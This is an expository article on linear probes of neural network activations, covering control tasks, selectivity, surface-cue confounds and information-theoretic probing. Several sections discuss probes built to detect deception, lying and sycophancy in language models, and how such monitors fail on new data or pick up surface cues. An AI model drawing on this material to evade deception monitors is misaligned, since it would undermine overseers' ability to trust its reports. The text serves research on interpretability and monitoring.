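# Linear probing of neural networks: the control-task critique and the return of probes for truth and deception

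## What a linear probe is and what it was used for

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about a chosen property. The property may belong to the input (is this word a noun?) or to the network's own behaviour (is this reply a lie?). Training changes only the classifier. Computational linguists made the method popular between 2015 and 2019, and between 2019 and 2021 several of them published serious doubts about what a high score proves. From late 2022 researchers took up probes again, hoping to detect truth, honesty and deception in large language models. Probes usually score well, but researchers disagree about what those scores show.

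### Layers, positions and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token position using the vectors at that position and others. As a result, "bank" in a sentence about rivers comes to have a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, written h below.

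Much of the early work on probing studied BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Its larger version has 24 layers, each of which produces an activation of 1,024 numbers for every token. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 240 activations, and none of the numbers is labeled. A linear probe tests whether some weighted sum of the numbers in an activation tracks a property that a person can name.

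### Training a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a method typical of current practice to build a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta. They presented each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one, and labelled each example according to the instruction. They cut the last five words off every fact so that the model could still have finished it truthfully or falsely.

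Next they ran the model over these texts and recorded its activations only at the tokens of the fact itself (7 tokens out of 56 in their printed example), because a probe with access to the word "deceptive" in the instruction could have classified the text from that word alone. A fact spans several tokens, so they had to reduce its activations to one score, either by taking the last token or by averaging over all of them. They compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and chose layer 12. Then they fitted the classifier and scored it on the 20% of facts they had held out.

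The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explained in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that if training could also change the model, its representations would adapt to the probing task, and the experiment would no longer measure what the model had learned in pretraining.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation, and w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The number b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on positive examples and low on negative ones. In practice it minimises the average of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives, often with a penalty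 on large weights. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

A second method needs no search at all. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ⁺, average those of the negative examples to get μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference-of-means direction, and θ·h is the score of a new activation. Turning scores into yes-or-no answers requires a threshold. A common choice is the midpoint between the scores of the two class means, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, proved that neutralising the difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient for erasing everything a linear classifier could use to predict a two-valued property.

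### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two entries, h₁ and h₂. Three true statements produce (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three false ones produce (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so θ, the difference between them, is (3, 1), and the score of an activation is 3h₁ + h₂. The means score 14 and 4, so the threshold is 9, halfway between them, and all six training statements fall on the correct side.

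Logistic regression with almost no penalty on large weights approaches a different direction, (2, −1), because it leaves the widest gap between the classes. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3.5, chosen to keep the numbers small, the threshold on 2h₁ − h₂ is 3.5, and all six statements again fall on the correct side. Both probes can now be tested on eight new statements.

| New statement | Activation | 3h₁ + h₂ (threshold 9) | 2h₁ − h₂ (threshold 3.5) |
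|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| True | (3, 2) | 11 | 4 |
| True | (2, 1) | 7 | 3 |
| True | (5, 3) | 18 | 7 |
| False | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| False | (2, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| False | (2, 4) | 10 | 0 |
| False | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |

Each probe classifies six of the eight statements correctly. Both misclassify the true statement at (2, 1) as false. The difference-of-means probe also misclassifies the false statement at (2, 4) as true, while logistic regression misclassifies the false statement at (2, 0), giving it a probability of σ(0.5), about 0.62, of being true. Despite their equal accuracy, the probes' directions are 45 degrees apart, and their weights on h₂ have opposite signs.

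This happens because h₁ and h₂ tend to rise together within each class, so logistic regression subtracts some h₂ to cancel the shared variation. Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe the same effect in *The Geometry of Truth*. When a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference, while the difference of means does not. The tilt helps separate the classes but makes it harder to identify the direction the model itself uses for truth. The two methods' directions can differ far more in real models than in the toy example. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of whether a model obeys its system prompt or its user, found an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.069 between them, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles.

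### Accuracy, false positive rate and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly, here 75%. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags as positive. The difference-of-means probe flags one of four false statements, so its rate is 25%. Both figures depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 9 to 10.5 reduces the false positive rate to zero and increases accuracy to 87.5%, without changing the probe's direction.

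AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The statements in the table form 16 true-false pairs, and the true statement scores higher on 3h₁ + h₂ in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio preferred AUROC to accuracy because no single threshold is comparable across types of probe, or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

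AUROC does not show whether a particular threshold still works. If every score in the table dropped by 8 on some new kind of text, AUROC would stay at 0.94, but the probe's accuracy at its old threshold would fall to five in eight. This matters because someone running a monitor has to fix the threshold in advance. When lies are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a probe with a 1% false positive rate will raise 999 false alarms in 100,000 replies, and at most 100 correct ones. Accuracy is misleading in this case, since a detector that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same replies.

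### Where probes came from

In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on static word vectors, an older type in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The classifiers predicted a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense from its vector alone, in seven languages from Basque to Swedish. He compared them with a baseline that always guessed the most common class and an approximate upper bound that gave each word its own most frequent class. He chose linear classifiers because they divide the vector space into one convex region per class, so high accuracy means that the nouns, for instance, sit together in one region. Part-of-speech accuracy was 94.4% for one popular type of vector.

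Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image recognition. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they put a probe after each of 16 successive blocks. The error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, falling at almost every step. They also found that the layers of a small digit-reading network reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, with only random weights, so a probe's score means little without something to compare it with.

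Language researchers had new models that learned from raw text, with no grammar built in, and did very well on practical tasks, but nobody could say what the models had learned. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a sentence's vector preserved the sentence's length, words and word order. Their classifiers, like many of the period, were not all linear. The researchers were surprised that a plain average of word vectors let a classifier pick the right length band 45% to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common band. The average of roughly zero-centred vectors tends to shrink as more are included, so its magnitude helps indicate the number of words.

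By 2018 researchers were interested in ELMo, a recurrent network from the Allen Institute for AI, and then in GPT and BERT. These models all compute a word's vector from its context. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) tested what the context added. For example, they tested whether a classifier that sees only the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" can tell that Mary did the pushing. They compared the full models with the models' own context-free input vectors and with a copy of ELMo whose upper weights were random. Context helped a great deal with syntax but only a little with meaning.

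Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used only linear probes for their main comparison, which covered seventeen tasks. On part of speech, a probe on ELMo scored 97.26%, against 90.49% for static vectors and 97.96% for the best purpose-built system. The gap was much larger for recognising names, where the probe scored 82.85 and the purpose-built system 91.38. Tenney, Das and Pavlick used non-linear probes to study BERT layer by layer. They found an order that a linguist would recognise, with parts of speech earliest, then phrases, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. For the phrase "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes' output at first pointed to Toronto being a city. It changed to an organisation, the sports team, after the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto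 as the thing smoked.

### Four claims behind one score

Liu and colleagues held that if a simple model can predict a linguistic property from the vectors alone, it is reasonable to conclude that the vectors encode it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) found that researchers drew various conclusions from good scores, about the quality of a representation, the readability or extractability of its contents, and sometimes how the model performs its task, often without defining the terms. It helps to separate four claims.

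The weakest claim is that the property can be predicted from the activations. A probe that clearly beats a sensible baseline on held-out data establishes this, at least for data of the same kind. The claim can be true for uninteresting reasons, as when a sentence's length can be predicted from the average of its word vectors. *How Language Models Choose Sides* goes further and treats an accurate direction as the expected result, arguing that a model that sometimes obeys the system prompt and sometimes the user must differ internally between the two cases. On this view, researchers need to test whether the probe has found anything beyond a record of the input's features.

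A stronger claim is that the activations encode the property in an accessible form. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of the computer code for an image of one. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person facing the lion. Similarly, later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, but linear probes do better on them. The claim assumes that the probe is too simple to compute the property itself, which is why Liu and colleagues used linear probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this assumption and proposed checking it with selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

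A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property, because the probe is fitted after the model is trained and the fitting doesn't involve the model's output. Tenney, Das and Pavlick wrote in 2019 that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." Evidence of use has to come from changing the activations and observing what the model then does. When Marks and Tegmark did this, probes with very similar accuracy differed widely in how far their directions could shift the model's answers.

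The last claim is that the probe will work as a detector on new data. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes, three of which had an AUROC of 1.000 on the held-back facts. On role-played scenes in which a character with a motive to lie answers either honestly or deceptively, the highest AUROC among the five was 0.706.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and the objections to probing apply to different ones. The worry that a probe has memorised its task applies to the claim of accessible encoding. If removing a property leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, that is evidence against the claim that the model uses it. A monitor could still work in that case, because it can rely on a by-product of lying for as long as the two occur together. A probe that fails on negated sentences is a bad detector of truth, but the model may still have a good representation of truth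 that the training data failed to pick out. Even an AUROC of 0.99 on entirely new data would not be evidence that the model relies on the direction the probe found.

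## Control tasks: has the probe learned the task by itself?

Training a probe means showing it the right answers, so its score may reflect what it learned from those answers as well as what the activations contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), a blog post about the work of Hewitt and Liang, uses a camera as an analogy. A neural network can learn to classify a camera's images, but nobody would say the camera had learned to do so. Likewise, if a language model's activation preserves the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can work out from it anything a reader could work out from the sentence.

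Hewitt and Liang therefore gave the same probe a second task, whose answers the model could not have learned in pretraining. They argued that a high score on that task had to come from the probe's own capacity to memorise.

### Building a control task

The construction depends on the difference between a word type and a word token. A type is a word in the abstract and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the carpenter saw the saw" has five tokens but only three types. (Tokens here are whole words.) For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 real tags at random for each type in the vocabulary. Every token then received its type's tag, whatever the word was doing in the sentence. One possible draw looks like this:

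| | the | carpenter | saw | the | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control tag | plural noun | preposition | adjective | plural noun | adjective |

Telling the verb "saw" from the noun "saw", as the real tags do, takes some knowledge of the context. A word's control tag is chosen at random and stays the same in every context. Because the choice is random, the model cannot have learned the tags in pretraining, but because each word keeps its tag, a probe can learn them if it can tell which word an activation came from. Hewitt and Liang drew the control tags in roughly the proportions found in real text, so that both tasks would have a similar mix of labels.

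Suppose the test data include "the carpenter sold the saw", and "sold" is the only one of these words that never occurred in training. A probe that has memorized the label of every training word will get the other four words right but can only guess at "sold". The highest expected score on a control task is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

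Selectivity is a probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control. Hewitt and Liang built a second pair of tasks from dependency grammar. In the real task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on, as "carpenter" depends on "saw" in the example. The control task again assigns rules at random, giving each word type one of three: always point to the word itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

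### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers between the activation and the answer. The hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. The part-of-speech results, in percent, were as follows.

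| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
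| Two hidden layers | 40% dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the control task. A probe that can learn arbitrary tags for nearly every word could also have learned the real tags by memorising each word's usual part of speech. The hidden-layer probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's representations encode parts of speech.

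The control score measures what a probe can do, but doesn't establish that the probe did the same thing on the real task. To look for evidence of this, Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes with those of ten one-hidden-layer probes. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the hidden layer had combined two separate signals, "ends in -s" and "is a name", into a category that the activation itself did not mark, but they did not test this.

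Dropout was the usual way of keeping a probe simple at the time. It sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, which discourages the probe from depending on any one of them. Dropout made the linear probe more selective but made the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers slightly less selective. It reduces overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that has memorised word types has no such gap, because the same types appear in the test data.

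Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The one-hidden-layer probe lost 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Ten units are evidently enough to distinguish 45 tags, but they leave less room for thousands of unrelated facts about individual words. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list. None of these measures worked across a broad range of settings, and even the best hidden-layer probe in the table is less selective than the most basic linear one.

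Later summaries tend to leave out part of this result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) presents control tasks as an answer to an objection against linear probes, although linear probes came out best and the control-task paper's main warning was about more expressive ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite mistake. It cites the high selectivity of a single linear layer as a safeguard against memorisation, but a linear probe that gets 71.2% of arbitrary tags right has memorised a great deal.

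The dependency results complicate the case for simple probes. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6. (The paper's running text gives 16.7, the figure with dropout.) The one-hidden-layer probe scored 92.3 on the real task but 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Even among probes tuned for selectivity, the most accurate on this task had two hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a more expressive probe to find it.

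### How a linear probe memorises

A weighted sum looks too simple to store a list of arbitrary answers, but it can store a long one when the activation has many entries. Take n activations h₁ to hₙ, each with d entries, and assign each a target y of +1 or −1 in any way at all. A linear probe reproduces the labels if it satisfies

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

This is a system of n equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. It has a solution for every choice of labels if n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With two entries per activation, as in the worked example of the previous section, a straight line can separate three such points in all eight possible ways. With four points, a line can't separate some labelings, such as alternating labels on the corners of a square.

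ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,025 points. If the activations of each word type lie close together, each type behaves roughly like one point, and the probe can store arbitrary tags for about a thousand types. The thousand most common words make up more than half of ordinary English text, which makes a control accuracy of 71.2% much less surprising. This account is rough, because the clusters have some width and the probe can also get some of the tags right for a longer list of types.

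### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang found, as earlier researchers had, that probes recognise parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they also found that selectivity was higher on the second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. They also tested an untrained network, which mixed ELMo's context-free word vectors using random weights. The control accuracies below are calculated from their other figures for the linear probe.

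| Activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

They suggested that the first layer, being closer to the input, makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, and that this alone could produce its 0.6-point lead in accuracy over the second. The comparison with the untrained network supports them. The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained network, and with a one-hidden-layer probe it is slightly less accurate, at 97.0 against 97.1. But probes on the second layer get less help from word identity, so they have to use other information, and the similar accuracy doesn't mean that ELMo's training taught this layer nothing about parts of speech. According to the blog post, the result only reopens the question of which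 layer is better. The pattern also reversed for dependencies, where the bilinear probe was marginally more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

This comparison treats control accuracy as varying with the activations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) argue that if control accuracy measured the probe alone, it would be the same whichever model the probe was attached to. They tested this on the small version of GPT-2, first with its pretrained weights and then with all its weights reset at random.

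One study compared two ordinary probes with its own method, which has no separate classifier. The method learns a sequence of vectors that, when placed before the input, lead the model itself to output the label.

| Method | Pretrained: real tags | Pretrained: control tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
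| One-hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Every method's control accuracy fell when the model's weights were random. The learned prompt's fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, barely above the 6.58% from always guessing the most common control tag. The learned prompt ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity on the pretrained model, at 19.80 points against 40.81 for logistic regression. But it ranks best by another common standard, how little a method learns from a random model.

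I think the objection succeeds against one reading of selectivity and leaves another standing.

Selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations, so it cannot rank models or layers unless we also know how easily a probe can recover word identity from each one. Randomising the network raised control accuracy in the ELMo experiment but lowered it for GPT-2, perhaps because the untrained ELMo network kept its trained word vectors while Li and colleagues reset everything. Selectivity can still fairly compare ordinary probes on the same frozen activations, as in the main ELMo result. This does not extend to the learned prompt, which changes the computation inside the model. Other critics used control functions and description length instead of random labels.

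### Why random labels say little about whole sentences

Probes for truth or deception usually assign one label to a whole statement or reply. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without mentioning word types. If the inputs are sentences, this is a different test from assigning random labels to word types.

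Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe, described in the previous section, had 612 examples, about 490 of them for training. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. By the argument above, a linear probe can fit any labelling of those training examples, even a random one, provided the points are in general position. Perfect training accuracy is therefore worthless as evidence. With balanced random labels, however, the same probe will average 50% on held-out sentences, because their labels are independent of the training data. Memorising helped in the original control task because "saw" had the same tag in training and testing, whereas each sentence here occurs only once.

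This holds for a probe of any size, so even a network with a billion weights would score 50%. Control accuracy is therefore the same for an expressive probe as for a simple one, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus a constant. For example, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, probed forecasting models for properties such as the volatility of a stretch of data, and gave each stretch a random label as a control. Control accuracy never exceeded 26.4%, where chance was 25%. Between the input and the end of the first layer, accuracy on the real labels rose by 26.71 points and selectivity by 26.70. Kim and Kim note that the design guarantees this agreement, and they call the control a sanity check on their pipeline.

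Other papers draw stronger conclusions from random or shuffled labels than the test supports. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives every question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D, and treats any accuracy above chance as a sign of the probe's capacity. But the paper uses five-fold cross-validation, which tests each question with a probe that has not trained on it, so capacity could not have raised accuracy above chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.332 with shuffled labels on a three-way task across 13 models, against 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. The gap shows that the real labels are predictable, but the accuracy with real labels had already shown that.

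Shuffling the labels still catches some mistakes. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that a pipeline which beats chance on random labels has a leak, usually in how it scales the data or divides them into folds. The control can also show that a metric is too easy to score well on. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a nonlinear probe to look for the colours of objects, and counted the probe as correct if the right colour was among its top ten guesses. For one Llama model, the probe scored 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing the common ones. The paper rightly rejected this result and five others like it.

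Some probes are scored on data they were not fitted to. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* takes difference-of-means directions from one set of contrasting texts and applies them unchanged to another. The number of weights is then not the main worry, and random directions are a natural second control alongside random labels, because they show how often an arbitrary direction would have done as well.

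### Surface cues

The greater danger with sentence labels is that they correlate with some other cue. If the false statements in a dataset are longer than the true ones, or the deceptive replies contain more apologies, a probe can learn the length or the apologies and will do well on held-out data from the same source. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem, because it breaks their connection with the cue as well as with truth or deception, and accuracy on the control falls to chance either way.

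In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 53 points lower, at 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. But a classifier that saw only the words of the description, weighted by how distinctive they were, reached 54.6%, just 9 points below the probe. A probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5%.

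For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the margin can be smaller still. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared its probes with the same kind of word-based classifier. On Gemma-3-12B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead was 0.03 to 0.08. The paper infers that the activations must hold structure that can't be recovered from the text. That inference is too strong, because the model computes its activations from the text. The lead shows only that the probe found more than word counts can capture, and a better text classifier might close the gap.

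### Controls rebuilt for the cue

Researchers can adapt the original construction once they have identified what recurs between training and test data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still assigned random values to word types for grammatical properties. For statistics about sequences of two or three words, they assigned the values to whole pairs or triples.

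Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did the same with position. They had a model reason step by step, copied its activation at each token into a second run in which it had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. They then trained a linear probe to predict the outcome from the activation. Activations from earlier tokens led to right answers more often than those from later ones, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting how far along the reasoning a token was. Position carries over to held-out questions because every piece of reasoning has a tenth token, just as most texts contain "the".

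One of their controls gives all activations at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real outcomes among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the outcome and the particular question. Averaged over 25 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes had an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. So a probe can read position from the activations, and position helps slightly in predicting the outcome, but it accounts for little of the real probes' performance. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B failed on a causal-judgement task, where it scored 0.524, slightly below its control with random labels by position.

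*Refit the Probe* (2026) accounts for position by swapping whole label sequences between inputs, so each sequence keeps its order but is paired with the wrong input. Its models track a changing state, such as the depth of nested brackets. On the bracket task, the control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, almost exactly the 24.23% achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

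Datta and colleagues instead allowed no word or token type to appear in both training and test data when they probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary. They are right about memorised words, but the separation does not exclude cues that apply to new words. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that could detect only a word's length might still beat chance.

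Braun's control targets cues of that kind. He studies benchmark contamination, in which a model has seen test questions during training, and uses a probe to try to separate suspect questions from ones the model has not seen. An earlier probe of this type had an AUROC of 0.698 on texts divided by date, where topic and style also differ. On deliberately contaminated models, with both sets of questions drawn from one dataset, its AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519, although those models had seen the questions just once or twice.

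Besides using random labels, Braun trains the strongest classifier he can build from surface differences. It uses the model's initial token vectors, short character sequences, simple measures such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities an independent language model assigns to the text. He defines excess separability as the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy.

The subtraction was itself biased. In simulations without contamination, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, 53% when it had 400 and 99% when it had 1,200. Adding features without adding examples made the classifier less accurate, so the probe's lead over it grew. Braun replaced the test with one based on how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, in which the surface classifier's score cancels out.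 To correct the new test for surface differences, he ran the same comparison between two groups of unseen questions. On real models, this correction varied more from one random split to another than the test statistic did under shuffled labels. Once he allowed for this variation, the p-value of his only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

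## Information in a representation and how easily it can be extracted

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score shows that a representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used a definition of what probing measures to argue that there is no difference between the two. They recommended using the best-performing probe a researcher can train, however large.

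### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Let T be the part of speech of a word drawn at random from a text. Its entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Eight equally common tags would give 3 bits. The English data that Pimentel and colleagues used has 16 tags of unequal frequency, and H(T) is 3.61. Now let R be the word's activation. H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation and can work out everything that follows from it. The mutual information between the two is the reduction:

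I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t|r), so nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly. A probe provides estimates, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy H_q(T|R) is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) for the correct tags, and it splits into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, and

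I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

For English, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23, so the activations carry at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 would give a correct but looser lower bound of 3.11 bits. A small probe may therefore badly understate the information in a representation, but even a large one cannot overstate it, apart from sampling error in the test data. On this view, "encoded or learned" is a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict the tags from the activations only if the activations contain that information.

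Pimentel and colleagues also objected to using control tasks to choose probes, because selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and memorising words is part of knowing a language. They drew a different conclusion from the hidden-layer probe that mistook "Systems" for a plural proper noun. They argued that the larger probes made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who wants to avoid misreading the model should prefer them.

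### The sentence already holds all the information

The same framework has a result that is awkward for probing. According to the data-processing inequality, a calculation cannot add information about anything outside its input. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S alone, so

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S))

Suppose also that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them, and since the recovery is itself a calculation, the inequality applies again in the other direction:

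I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S)

The two quantities are therefore equal. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does.

The assumption that different sentences never produce the same activations is mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so a coincidence would have probability zero if computers did not round numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, which process text left to right and include GPT-2 and Llama but not BERT. They show that, with probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also found no coincidences in about 5 billion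 comparisons among 100,000 prompts.

They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the activation. It reconstructed all of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. They concluded that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing." *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the same proof, treating the existence of a unique answer as settled and the amount of computation needed to find it as the remaining problem.

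The proof also covers untrained networks, which has an odd consequence for truth probes. Whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on its wording and on the world. If the facts are held fixed, the text of a clear statement determines whether it is true, so by this measure the text contains all the information about its truth. So do the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about Paris. Mutual information measures what a reader could extract if they already knew how every possible activation relates to the truth, and that reader could judge the statement without a language model.

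The goal of probing therefore cannot be only to measure information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. They also acknowledged that simpler probes might show how easily information can be extracted, but they knew of hardly any attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously and did not offer a definition themselves. Counting a probe's layers would not be enough to define it, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

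An activation can contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. Suppose it has two entries, h₁ and h₂, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they differ. The activation determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But logistic regression extracts 0 bits, because neither entry alone helps predict the property, and it can do no better than give every case a probability of one half. If the next layer adds a third entry, the product h₁h₂, a linear probe can extract the whole bit, because h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ is 1 when the first two entries differ and 0 when they match. The third entry adds no information, since it is computed from the other two, but it gives the probe a product that the probe could not compute itself.

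This explains why Alain and Bengio found that linear probes do better on later layers, even though these cannot hold more information than earlier ones. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) generalize the point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, but for an observer with limited power, a deterministic calculation can create usable information. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman play from the rules of its games alone.

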